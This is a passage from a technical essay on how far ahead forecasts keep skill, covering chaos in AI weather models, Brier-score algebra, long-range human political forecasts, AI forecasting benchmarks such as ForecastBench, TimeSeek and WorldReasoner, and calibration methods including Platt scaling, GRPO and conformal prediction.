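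This weakens the inference from AI models to the atmosphere, because a model can lack the butterfly effect even when the system it learned from has it. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) also reports that four newer models, which produce ensembles, have trouble reproducing the fast early growth of small errors, though it tested only one starting date. A general AI forecaster should therefore be wary of judging its horizon from its own simulations. If its simulated futures stay close together for a long time, that may only reflect what its training data left out.

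Scores in real use have been more modest. According to *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026), AI models built for ordinary weather forecasting often do worse than climatology after about ten days. Since 2025, ECMWF has run the AI Weather Quest, a live competition for longer ranges. Each week, teams give probabilities that temperature, rainfall and air pressure three and four weeks ahead will fall in each fifth of their historical range. According to *AIFS-SUBS* (2026), the reference forecast treats all five as equally likely. *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (2026) presents MicroDuet, which combines two statistically corrected forecasts. It won the first season, placing first for every variable and lead time, ahead of six government agencies and 34 teams. But in ECMWF's *Newsletter #187*, the organisers still describe beating climatology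 at three to four weeks as challenging.

### Why the horizon depends on the length of the record

Skill usually fades gradually, so the point at which it "ends" depends partly on how hard anyone looks. A simple example is a monthly series whose values follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.9 from one month to the next. Values h months apart then have a correlation of 0.9^h. Someone who knows today's value can account for a share 0.9^(2h) of the variance h months ahead, which leaves a forecast whose standard deviation is √(1 − 0.9^(2h)) times that of climatology. The expected CRPS of a calibrated bell-curve forecast is proportional to its standard deviation, so

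skill = 1 − √(1 − 0.9^(2h))

| Lead time | Correlation with today's value | Skill over climatology |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| 5 months | 0.59 | 0.19 |
| 10 months | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| 20 months | 0.12 | 0.01 |

Because skill never reaches zero, the forecaster's horizon is the lead time beyond which its record is too short to distinguish the remaining skill from luck.

Vonich and Hakim show how to calculate this for correlations. Their 61 forecasts shared some errors, so they were worth about 52 independent ones. With 52, the correlation between forecast and outcome has to be at least 0.32 to pass a test at the 1% level. A larger sample lowers the threshold, and they note that more cases would probably have extended their own 33 days slightly. Applying the same formula to the monthly series gives the lead time at which the true correlation falls to the threshold, where the forecaster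 has roughly an even chance of passing the test:

| Independent forecasts | Smallest correlation that passes | Detectable horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.69 | about 4 months |
| 52 | 0.32 | about 11 months |
| 520 | 0.10 | about 22 months |
| 5,200 | 0.03 | about 33 months |

The forecaster is equally skilled in every row. Scoring ten times as many forecasts lengthens its measured horizon by about 11 months, although the additional skill detected is tiny.

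Long records are also hard to get. Making 520 non-overlapping forecasts of one series, each 22 months ahead, would take about 950 years. A forecaster can pool many series instead, but these often respond to the same events. A rise in energy prices can push up inflation in dozens of countries at once, so a hundred national forecasts may provide only as much information as a few independent ones.

A fixed standard of usefulness avoids some of this. Meteorologists often count a forecast as useful while its departures from the seasonal average have a correlation of at least 0.6 with the observed departures. By that standard, Vonich and Hakim's adjusted forecasts were useful for 27.5 days instead of 33. The monthly series falls to 0.6 at about five months however many forecasts there are, although a short record gives a poor estimate of that point. An AI forecaster that claims a horizon should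 therefore state how much skill it counts as enough and how many independent cases it has, because finding no detectable skill beyond four months means much less after ten forecasts than after five thousand.

### How a confident forecaster ends up below the base rate

The calculation above assumes that the forecaster widens its forecast by exactly the right amount as the lead time grows. If it stays too confident, its skill can fall below zero. For a yes-or-no event, simple algebra gives the size of the loss.

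Let q be the true probability of the event, r the reference forecast (here a base rate) and p the forecaster's report. Since the event happens with probability q, the expected Brier score of any report x is

q(1 − x)² + (1 − q)x² = q(1 − q) + (x − q)²

The term q(1 − q) is the part of the score that comes from chance, and nobody can avoid it. It cancels when the forecaster's expected score is subtracted from the reference's, leaving

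expected gain over the reference = (r − q)² − (p − q)²

The quantity (r − q)² measures how much there was to know beyond the base rate, and (p − q)² measures how far the forecast was from the true probability. Suppose the base rate r is 20%, the true probability q is 30% and the forecast p is 50%. The gain is 0.01 − 0.04 = −0.03, so the forecaster does worse than someone who repeats the base rate.

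This forecaster was right that the event was more likely than usual, but it moved 30 points from the base rate when the evidence justified 10. Any forecast between 20% and 40% would have beaten the base rate, so a forecaster can overshoot and still beat it as long as it moves less than twice as far as it should.

As lead time grows, current information becomes less useful for predicting the outcome. If the process is stable, q approaches r, and the gain approaches −(p − r)², which is never positive. Past its horizon, the forecaster can do no better than report the base rate, which gives a gain of zero. If it keeps saying 50% for events that happen 20% of the time, it scores 0.09 worse per question, on average, than the base rate would.

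Weather forecasts have the same problem. A single forecast far beyond its limit still shows detailed storms, but their locations are unrelated to those of the real ones. Buizza and Leutbecher point out that its squared error eventually reaches twice the variance of climatology, whereas always predicting the seasonal average gives an error equal to that variance. An ensemble can also score worse than climatology if its spread is too wide or too narrow. This is probably part of why AI weather models score worse than climatology after ten days instead of levelling off at its score.

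Evaluators can't observe q for a single event, but with enough questions they can estimate the average gain over the base rate. This gain equals the forecaster's resolution (how well its forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones) minus its miscalibration.

### Human forecasts over 25 years

The longest scored record of human judgment on political questions comes from Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. In 1988 and 1997, they asked a total of 47 participants how likely particular countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also asked about changes to national borders, including secessions. The last of these questions resolved in 2022. The table compares the participants' average Brier scores, where lower is better, with those of a forecast that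 always gave the base rate.

| Question and lead time | Share that happened | Base rate | Specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Nuclear, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

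Only one of the 42 countries on the two lists had changed nuclear status after five years, so predicting almost no change scored as well as the nuclear specialists did. Their raw scores were best at that horizon, but their advantage over the base rate appeared only at ten years. At 25 years, their error was still half the base rate's. On borders, the skill implied by these rounded scores fell from about 0.36 at ten years to 0.12 at 25, and specialists did no better than anyone else.

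The nuclear specialists did better because they knew more about which countries were close to a bomb. Their resolution was 0.046, against 0.023 for the others, while miscalibration was tiny for both groups (0.002 and 0.003).

The comparison unfairly favored the base rates, because they were calculated from the outcomes themselves and nobody could have known them in 1988 or 1997. The forecasters also spent only about a minute on each country, and both conditions make beating the base rate impressive.

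But the evidence is thin. The nuclear data contain ten positive outcomes across the three lead times, and five of them are Pakistan's 1998 tests, counted once for each list and deadline they satisfied. The researchers' test of specialists against base rates (p = 0.02) treats all 126 combinations of country and lead time as separate cases. The weather test corrected for this kind of overlap, and with a similar correction the nuclear result might well not be significant. Tetlock and colleagues also deliberately chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success, and they say this biased the test in the forecasters' favor. In Tetlock's earlier work with forecasts of up to five years, experts had trouble beating simple extrapolation when predicting changes in leadership, policy and economic indicators. The study is good evidence that some political questions can have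 a horizon of decades, but an AI forecaster can't use it to identify which other questions do.

Older forecasts are of little help. For *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Luke Muehlhauser of the grantmaking foundation Open Philanthropy looked for past forecasts of ten years or more that the foundation could learn from. Many were too vague to check. One from 1964 predicted "reliable" weather forecasts some time between 1972 and 1988 without defining how accurate they would have to be. Most gave no probabilities, and he usually had no simple reference forecast to show whether being right took skill. Predicting in 1990 that the world population would exceed five billion in 2000, for example, would have taken none, because the population was already above that.

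### When the long questions are the easy ones

Online forecasting sites have far more data, with precise questions and probabilities. *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, by niplav, analysed about 45,000 forecasts from each of two such sites, Metaculus and PredictionBook, with lead times of up to ten years. It defined the horizon as the lead time at which forecasts become no better than random guessing, and estimated it by fitting curves to the scores and extending them.

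The estimates ranged from less than a day to about 10²¹ years. For PredictionBook, one type of curve gave 18 years and another gave 75 days from the same pooled forecasts. Estimates this far apart reflect the choice of curve more than the forecasters' skill.

The curves had little trend to fit. Across all forecasts, the correlation between lead time and error was 0.02 on Metaculus and −0.02 on PredictionBook, so PredictionBook forecasts were very slightly more accurate at longer lead times. But when niplav compared forecasts on the same question, those made closer to the outcome were generally more accurate on both sites.

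These findings are consistent if people ask easier questions about the distant future. Suppose all the short-range questions on a site are about close elections. Always forecasting the base rate of 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25, and forecasters manage 0.20. The long-range questions are about whether something dramatic will happen within ten years, and only 5% resolve yes. A forecaster who says 5% every time scores 0.0475. That looks four times better than the election score, even though these forecasts have zero skill and the election forecasts have a skill of 0.2.

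Leaving out unresolved questions, as niplav had to, also introduces bias. A question about whether something will happen by 2040 can enter the data today only if the event has already happened or something has ruled it out, so the long-range questions in the data are unrepresentative.

To avoid the first problem, an evaluator can ask the same question at several lead times, as ForecastBench does with its data series, and compare each forecast with a reference for that question. The reference also has to suit the length of the period. An event with a 1% chance each year has a 22% chance of happening at least once in 25 years, if the years are independent. If the evaluator used 1% as the reference for both periods, a forecaster who only converted the annual rate to a 25-year rate would look skilled at long range.

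Some events still have no usable base rate. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so a forecaster who relies on the frequency since then will predict 0% and score perfectly until one is used, when the forecast will be catastrophically wrong. Open Philanthropy had a similar difficulty because many of its own forecasts concerned things that had no clear precedent or had never happened.

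Evaluators can always construct a base rate by choosing a group of similar cases, but the choice affects the measured skill. Of the 21 nuclear candidates in Tetlock's 1988 list, three went on to declare themselves nuclear powers, a base rate of 14%. Among all 200 or so countries, the rate would have been 1.5%. Suppose a forecaster knows only which countries are on the list, and gives 14% for each of those and 0% for every other country. Its measured skill is zero on the list alone, but about 0.13 across all countries.

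For a one-off event, a forecaster can only take its horizon from questions it considers similar, and it should name those questions so that others can dispute the comparison. Muehlhauser suggests other references, such as a poll of broadly educated people when the forecast is made, or a straight-line continuation of the trend where data exist. The forecaster has to record both at the start, since nobody can reliably reconstruct in 2036 what an uninformed person would have said in 2026.

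## How accuracy changes with lead time in AI forecasters

AI forecasters have no record comparable to the 25-year one that Tetlock and colleagues collected for people. Today's leading systems have been scored mostly on questions that resolved within about six months. Over that range, the tests show fairly clearly how the systems compare with skilled humans, but less clearly how fast their accuracy falls as lead time grows.

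### Level with humans over a few months

For its July 2026 results on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether each leading system's accuracy differed from that of the superforecasters. The p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least as large, in the same direction, if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. It was 0.41 for the top system, from Cassi AI, 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI entries, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05 before they call a difference real, so none of these systems was detectably better or worse than the superforecasters. This doesn't show that they are equally accurate, because a test with few resolved questions can miss a real gap.

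ForecastBench has dataset questions, which a computer generates from series such as economic statistics, and market questions, which come from forecasting platforms. AI systems had already caught up on the dataset questions by May, and in July Cassi's system also ranked above the median superforecaster on the market questions. The Institute considers the July result more significant because market questions often concern one-off events, whereas dataset questions reward looking up a lot of data and working out base rates.

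The July announcement doesn't separate results for short and long lead times, but its timetable indicates how long those lead times could be. A system enters the main leaderboard 50 days after submission, so its first ranking there can only use forecasts with lead times of 50 days or less. A preliminary leaderboard, on which 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters, typically lists a system after about ten days. Cassi has modified its system since January 2026, so the current version had at most six months of results. Because the superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, no comparison with them could yet cover a lead time of more than two years.

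The age of the human forecasts is also the main complaint in Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. It objects that the Institute compares AI systems that improve every month with one set of human forecasts from 2024. It also objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although earlier research found that teams do better. The Institute accepts part of this criticism. Because the humans and the newest systems answered different questions, it has to adjust statistically for the difference, and it warns that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

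"Parity" seems to mean parity with superforecasters working alone, not in teams. Updating matters less here, because measuring how accuracy changes with lead time requires forecasts that stay fixed after a known date.

Good Judgment also suspects that some systems are repeating market prices. The Institute once found a correlation of 0.994 between the forecasts of an older model, GPT-4.5, and the market prices it had been shown. If the leading systems do something similar, their horizon on questions with market prices may be the same as the market's, and they would have little basis for forecasting events that nobody trades on.

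The forecasting site Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by running a tournament for bots and asking its best human forecasters, the Pros, some of the same questions at the same time. It hides the Pros' forecasts from the bots. For each shared question, it calculates a score of 100 × ln(b/p), where b is the probability that a team of the ten best bots gave to the actual outcome and p is the probability that the Pro team gave. A negative score means the bots did worse.

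In the second quarter of 2025, the bots' average score against the Pros was −20.03. Metaculus reported a score of −1.25 over 99 questions for Spring 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37 (one-sided p = 0.247). If the Pros gave 80% to what happened, a score of −20.03 means the bots gave it about 65%, and −1.25 means they gave it 79%. For the summer season, Wilson (2026) reports a score of −0.26 (two-sided p = 0.935) in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. Individual Pros still took the top four places and six of the top ten on a combined leaderboard. Good Judgment had cited the Pros' large lead over the bots as evidence that humans were ahead, but that lead had nearly disappeared by the spring.

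Lead times were short in both seasons. Spring questions opened between 7 January and 15 April and resolved by the end of May, so the longest possible lead time was just under five months. Typical questions were how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter, or whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before 15 March. Summer questions began opening on 18 May, according to Metaculus's announcement, and Wilson published the results on 1 December, so the longest possible lead time was six and a half months.

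*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) reports a third comparison, in which eight recent models answered 287 questions as though the date were 1 July 2026, using only material published before then. On the 54 questions with a matching market on Polymarket, the best models were as accurate as the market price. Over the whole set, however, the best model's squared error was only about 31% lower than the error from answering 50% every time. On about a quarter of the questions, the models did worse on average than that constant 50%. Those questions had at most five months to resolve, so AI forecasters can match a prediction market and still make large errors at short lead times.

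### Why models beat the market early and lose to it late

*TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) tested ten language models on the same questions at different lead times. The questions came from 150 yes-or-no markets on Kalshi, a regulated US exchange, with 30 each from politics, sports, macroeconomics, science and technology, and finance. The markets stayed open for 2 to 337 days, with a median of 89. The models forecast each market's outcome at five checkpoints, when 1%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 99% of the market's life had passed. They did this once with web search, restricted to pages from before the checkpoint, and once without search, making 15,000 forecasts in total. The models had no access to the market's price.

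Skill here compares each model's forecast with the market price at the same moment. With search, four models beat the market just after it opened: Claude Opus 4.5 (+0.167), Kimi-k2.5 (+0.118), GPT-5.2 (+0.085) and Kimi-k2 (+0.011). A quarter of the way from open to close, only Claude was still ahead, at +0.059, and from the halfway point onward no model was. Near the close, skill ranged from −0.734 for Gemini 3 Pro to −1.736 for Intellect-3.

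A model's skill is measured against the market, so it falls whenever the market's error shrinks faster than the model's. Because the market improved as traders learned more, lower skill near the close does not by itself show that AI forecasters are less accurate then than at longer lead times. Near the close, the market price is often close to 0% or 100%. If it implies 98% and the event happens, a model that gave 90% has 25 times the market's Brier score, even though both were confident and right.

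The skill scores contain enough information to separate the models' accuracy from the market's. Each model's overall skill S is a weighted average of its skill s at the five checkpoints, with weights that depend on the market's Brier score R at each:

S = w₁s₁ + … + w₅s₅, where wᵢ = Rᵢ / (R₁ + … + R₅)

Lee and colleagues give S and all five values of s for ten models, which makes ten equations for the five unknown weights. The solution is about 0.31, 0.24, 0.19, 0.16 and 0.10, which reproduces all ten overall scores to within 0.001. So the market's Brier score fell by roughly two thirds between the first checkpoint and the last. Multiplying the market's score at each checkpoint by 1 − s gives a model's own Brier score on the same scale. The table sets the market's opening score at 100. Lower numbers are better, and the estimates are accurate to within a few points.

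| Share of market's life passed | Market price | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | Claude Opus 4.5 without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 83 | 102 |
| 25% | 76 | 71 | 100 |
| 50% | 62 | 70 | 104 |
| 75% | 52 | 60 | 102 |
| 99% | 31 | 57 | 101 |

With search, Claude's error fell by about 31% over the life of a market, even though its measured skill dropped from +0.167 to −0.829. The other nine models' errors also fell between the first and last checkpoints, by about a fifth to a half. The AI forecasts became more accurate as the outcome approached, but the market improved faster.

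The column without search is flat. Claude had only its training data to draw on at every checkpoint, so asking it closer to the outcome made no difference. GPT-5.2 without search is also flat, at around 90. For a model that can't look anything up, the lead time that matters runs from the end of its training data to the outcome. If the training data ended in March, a forecast made in December about an event the following January has a lead time of about ten months, though the person asking may think of it as one month. An AI forecaster should therefore give the date of its latest evidence when it states how far ahead it can see.

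The early advantage over the market may be due more to thin trading than to the model's forecasting ability. Lee and colleagues suggest that few people trade in a market's first days, so a model with web search can find public information before the price reflects it. They also give no confidence intervals, and with 150 markets, an advantage as small as Kimi-k2's +0.011 could easily be luck.

Results also varied by subject. Over all checkpoints, Claude beat the market in sports (+0.294) and macroeconomics (+0.163), but every model lost to it in politics and finance. Searching improved the macroeconomic forecasts of all ten models and made the political forecasts of seven of them worse. GPT-5.2 was nearly level with the market on politics without search, at −0.005, and fell to −0.484 with it. More evidence doesn't automatically extend a forecaster's reach. (Lee and colleagues propose that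 models learn when to defer to the market.)

TimeSeek's results can't give a skill horizon in days, because its checkpoints are set at fractions of each market's lifetime. The first checkpoint came about 88 days before the close for the median market, two days before for the shortest and eleven months before for the longest. A table that grouped the same forecasts by days until the close would be more useful here.

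### Accuracy as the date approaches

*WorldReasoner* (Chi, Chamoun et al., 2026) measured accuracy directly, without using a market as the reference. It tested Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Flash on questions that had already resolved, hiding all evidence from after a simulated date. The models answered each question at several points in its forecast window, which runs from the first date someone could reasonably have asked the question to the date it resolved.

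| Simulated date | Share of answers correct |
|---|---|
| First third of the window | about 62–65% |
| Middle third | between the rows above and below |
| Late (67–95% of the window) | between the rows above and below |
| One day before resolution | about 77–80% |
| Live web access | about 86–94% |

With live web access, the models could find reports published after the event, so the 86–94% is an upper bound on accuracy, not a forecasting result. The more informative result is the rise of about 15 points between the first third and the final day. It agrees with the falling errors in TimeSeek, and differences in question difficulty can't explain it because the questions are the same at each lead time.

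Early evidence may have helped some of these models very little. Without search, the two Gemini models answered about two thirds of a similar set of questions correctly, which is no worse than their early score with search. The comparison is loose, because the models in the timing experiment also had to draw a graph of causes and effects, and this extra task reduced accuracy across six models from 68.8% to 64.4%. Chi and colleagues also count only whether the chosen answer was right, so a correct answer gets the same credit whether the model was 55% or 95% sure. These figures therefore can't show whether the models lowered their confidence at longer lead times.

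*LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of turning the same collected evidence into a forecast. In the usual one-pass approach, a language model reads all the evidence together and gives an answer. In the paper's method, called Likelihood Elicitation and Aggregation, the model first supplies a base rate, or a computer calculates one from past data. The model then judges separately how strongly each piece of evidence supports each outcome, and a fixed formula combines these judgments with the base rate.

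Chen and colleagues compared their method with the one-pass approach at lead times of 7, 30 and 60 days. Their method's advantage on a composite accuracy score grew from 6.8 points at 7 days to 11.9 points at 60. The difference in overconfidence, meaning how far stated confidence exceeds actual accuracy, grew from 13.3 points to 23.3. They explain that the one-pass approach keeps committing firmly to one option as the evidence becomes more indirect, while their method spreads its probability more widely.

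These numbers describe the gap between two methods, and neither set gives the accuracy of AI forecasts at 60 days. The gap may have widened because one-pass forecasts deteriorated faster, or because the new method happened to suit the questions with long lead times. Still, the explanation fits the way overconfidence hurts a forecaster more as its evidence weakens. The base rate was the most important part of the method. Without it, the composite score fell from 0.728 to 0.643, slightly below the one-pass approach's 0.651.

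### Changing the answer without following the change

The clearest failure at a fixed lead time comes from a test of whether AI models can predict what researchers will work on. Wu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *RAP*, sorted 356,357 dated papers into fields, mostly within AI, and divided each field into research directions, such as reading speech from video within speech recognition. In one type of question, models predicted whether a direction's share of its field's papers would rise or fall over the next six months compared with the previous six. In another, they predicted which of several directions would gain the most.

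The models answered the same questions at five dates, six months apart, from January 2024 to January 2026. They also answered each question again after the six months had passed, when they could search the relevant papers. These later answers can separate a failure to predict a change from a failure to recognise one.

Without search, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol predicted the direction of change correctly 53.05% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It picked the biggest gainer 37.90% of the time, compared with 33.33% for guessing. Search raised its hindsight accuracy on the direction questions by 20.3 points, to about 73%, but across the models, search improved forecasts only slightly or made them worse. The models changed their forecasts from one date to the next, but only their hindsight answers reliably followed the actual shifts.

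This matters when judging a forecaster by how it updates. A steady forecast, like the professionals' ten-year inflation figure, doesn't show whether the forecaster knows anything. In Wu and colleagues' study, by contrast, the models revised their answers and adjusted their searches in ways that looked like responses to news, but the revisions didn't reliably make the forecasts right.

Part of the difficulty may come from errors in how a model sorted the papers, which could make some recorded shifts wrong. When two researchers checked 100 of the papers, one researcher's choices overlapped with the model's for 78% of them and the other's for 63%. But the hindsight questions used the same sorting, and the better models did well on those. The questions are also about changes in share, so a forecaster gets no credit for saying that the most popular direction will still be popular in six months,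 which would usually be right. For changes in research attention, six months already seems close to or beyond the skill horizon of current models, measured against guessing. The same models might look skilled at predicting the shares themselves over a much longer period.

### The missing years

None of these tests contains resolved AI forecasts made several years ahead. Since 2024, ForecastBench has collected forecasts up to ten years ahead, but a three-year forecast from July 2024 won't resolve until July 2027, and a ten-year one won't resolve until 2034. By comparison, EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions from four platforms that pool people's forecasts, with lead times from hours to years.

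Alexander writes that the field now needs to learn how AI forecasters' success declines on less traditional kinds of question. Lead time is especially hard to study because the systems that made the forecasts are obsolete by the time the results arrive. A ten-year forecast scored in 2034, for example, will have come from a 2024 model. Newer models may have longer horizons, but nobody can assume so, because more capable models tended to do worse at the longest lead time in the simulated world.

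At any given time, the forecasts that have resolved after two years come from older models than those that resolved after a week. If an evaluator pools them, accuracy will appear to fall with lead time partly because the older models were worse at every lead time. To avoid this, the evaluator has to compare short-range and long-range forecasts that the same model made on the same day.

Extending a curve from the available results wouldn't help much either. TimeSeek and WorldReasoner both show errors growing with lead time, but only over months. As niplav's estimates showed, the resulting horizon would depend mostly on the choice of curve. An AI forecaster that gives 35% for high inflation in 2036 has no track record at that lead time.

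Researchers can get some of this evidence without waiting by giving a model only material from before a past date and scoring its forecasts at once, as Chi and colleagues did. The simulated date can't be earlier than the end of the model's training data, since a model trained on later text may already contain the outcome. In December 2026, a fair test at a lead time of three years therefore needs a model whose training data ended by December 2023. GPT-4o qualifies, because Chi and colleagues date the end of its data to October 2023. Having it forecast the same questions a week, a month and three years ahead would show how quickly one older model's accuracy declined with lead time. The test would not directly measure current systems, but it would provide the first accuracy measurement at a lead time longer than months.

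## Why calibration fails outside the conditions in which it was learned

Until long-range AI forecasts have resolved, a system that gives probabilities for 2036 is relying on calibration it learned from forecasts made only months ahead. That calibration may not carry over, because the same forecaster can be well calibrated on one set of questions and badly calibrated on another.

Suppose a forecaster answers 400 yes-or-no questions and gives only probabilities of 80% or 20%. Half resolve within a month and half take a year. The table shows how many of the events happened, using invented figures.

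| Forecast | Short questions | Long questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 160 of 200 |
| 20% | 10 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 40 of 200 |

Over all 400 questions, the forecaster is perfectly calibrated. But it is underconfident on the short-term questions, where its 80% should have been 90%, and overconfident on the long-term ones, where its 80% should have been 70%. The errors cancel only because the set contains equal numbers of each. Someone who asks only long-term questions will get overconfident answers, even though the forecaster is perfectly calibrated on the full set.

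Miscalibration on a small group barely changes the overall calibration figures. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) gives the example of a medical predictor that is calibrated for the general population but miscalibrated for the few patients with a certain medical history. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) proposes a stricter standard, multicalibration, which requires a predictor to be calibrated within every group that an efficient algorithm could identify from the data. A forecaster could apply this standard to groups defined by subject and lead time, but it would need outcomes for each group, and no AI forecaster has any for ten-year questions.

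Calibration already varies a lot by subject at short range. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) gave language models 150 prediction-market questions from early 2025, 25 in each of six subjects. They measured expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across forecasts grouped by stated confidence. GPT-5's error ranged from 0.09 in geopolitics to 0.26 in sports. Adding news articles reduced its error from 0.20 to 0.14 in finance but raised it from 0.23 to 0.30 in technology.

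These estimates are rough because each rests on 25 questions. The scoring also probably mixed up confidence in an answer with the probability of "yes". GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the geopolitics questions correctly but got a Brier score of 0.40, and its score could not have been worse than 0.34 if it had put at least 50% on every answer it chose.

Calibration is uneven in prediction markets too. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) found that prices in political markets were too close to 50% at nearly all lead times. One week before resolution, a political contract priced at 70 cents corresponded to a probability of about 83%.

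### Rescaling probabilities on past questions

The simplest correction, Platt scaling, adjusts a forecaster's probabilities using a formula fitted to past results. It works with log odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p):

log odds of corrected forecast = a × (log odds of original forecast) + b

When the intercept b is zero, a slope a above 1 pushes forecasts towards 0% or 100%, and a slope below 1 pulls them towards 50%. The method assumes that future questions will need the same a and b as past ones.

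*AIA Forecaster* (2025), the technical report on an AI forecasting system, used a fixed slope of √3 (about 1.73), which turns 70% into 81% and 90% into 98%, and this significantly improved the system's accuracy. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) applied the same slope to a different set of AI forecasts, on the reasoning that language models tend to hedge towards 50%. The average Brier score got worse, rising from 0.1517 to 0.1542. The slope was evidently too steep for the second set of forecasts.

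The forecaster in the first table needs a slope of about 1.58 on short questions and 0.61 on long ones. Fitting one slope to all 400 questions would give exactly 1, which leaves the forecasts unchanged. A slope of √3 would turn its 80% forecasts into 92%, which is nearly right for the short questions but much worse than 80% for the long ones. The avoidable part of the Brier score on the long questions, which is the squared distance from the true 70%, would rise from 0.010 to 0.047.

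Fitting a separate slope for each lead time would solve this if enough questions had resolved at each lead time. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) took a similar approach on ForecastBench, fitting a separate adjustment for each of nine question sources. But the adjustment adds the same amount to the log odds of every forecast from a source, so it can correct a general lean towards "yes" but not overconfidence in both directions. The paper also warns that its calibration results may be optimistic. It corrected each forecast with a formula fitted to all the others, which could include forecasts of the same question made on other dates, so the results don't establish how well the correction works on unseen questions.

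Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) object in *CHAIN* that such corrections ignore why the forecasts went wrong. For example, a model may treat five articles that repeat one fact as five independent pieces of evidence. Their system looks for chains of cause and effect leading to the outcome, discards chains that largely overlap, and combines the rest with the language model's own estimate. The method in *LEAP*, which also intervenes earlier in the process, judges each piece of evidence separately. It cut expected calibration error from 0.184 to 0.088.

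Both approaches make sense when there is evidence to weigh. But when CHAIN finds no chain, its final forecast is the language model's own estimate, so CHAIN offers no extra protection when evidence is lacking.

### Training on resolved questions

Developers can also train the model to be calibrated. In reinforcement learning, a model makes forecasts, receives a reward for each one, and shifts towards answers that received higher rewards. If the reward is a proper score, the best strategy is to report honest probabilities.

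In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained GLM-4.5-Air to search for evidence and forecast 1,028 prediction-market events, most of them at several dates before resolution. On later events, its Brier score improved from 0.731 to 0.626. Giving every outcome equal probability scored 0.771; the usual 0.25 baseline doesn't apply because these questions can have more than two outcomes. Training maximised the average score over its own questions, whose forecast dates ran from August 2025 to February 2026, so the reward didn't depend on how the model would answer a question about 2036.

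Even on familiar questions, the reward is noisy. If a model says a die has a one-in-six chance of landing on six, it gets a smaller reward when the die lands on six than a model that wrongly said 100%. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, tested how much this noise matters using arithmetic problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. He treated each answer as a percentage chance, drew a random yes or no from it, and rewarded a small model based only on the draw. In one of two runs, the model learned almost as well as when he rewarded it for the correct number, but in the other it did little better than a model rewarded only for using the right format.

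Levy then replaced outcomes with market prices, which are less noisy. After training on 512 Polymarket questions, a model with 1.5 billion parameters came closer to market prices than the much larger Claude Sonnet 3.5. But a model trained this way also learns the market's mistakes, including its tendency to price political events too close to 50%.

The training method Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The division is a small detail of the method, but it can ruin calibration when outcomes involve chance.

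Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening, and a model's two sampled answers are 90% and 99%. The reward is the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. If the event happens, 99% earns 0.095 more than 90%. If it doesn't, 99% earns 2.30 less. The correct answer, 90%, therefore earns more on average. But dividing the rewards by their standard deviation makes the gap the same size in both cases. The 99% answer then earns more on average, because the event happens nine times out of ten, so training pushes the model towards 99%.

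Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found this effect when they trained a model to predict whether disrupting a gene would strongly affect a cell. The expected calibration error was 0.29 with standard GRPO and 0.036 without the division, while accuracy hardly changed (67% and 68%). They tested the model on genes it hadn't trained on, but from the same kind of experiment. Ye and colleagues also leave out the division, and show that it can make forecasts either too extreme or too cautious when there are several possible outcomes.

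### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction leaves the model alone and uses its past errors to put an interval around each new forecast. An inflation forecaster who wanted a 90% interval could follow these steps:

1. Take 99 past forecasts that played no part in building the model, and record how far each was from the outcome.
2. Sort the errors and find the 90th smallest, say 0.4 percentage points.
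3. Report the next forecast as plus or minus 0.4 points.

This works if the new error is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that all 100 errors were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. The forecaster doesn't need to assume that errors follow a bell curve or even have a good model, because a bad model gets wide intervals.

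Long-range forecasts violate the assumption that errors are exchangeable in two ways. Errors in one-month forecasts aren't exchangeable with errors in ten-year forecasts. After a regime change, new errors aren't exchangeable with old ones even at the same lead time.

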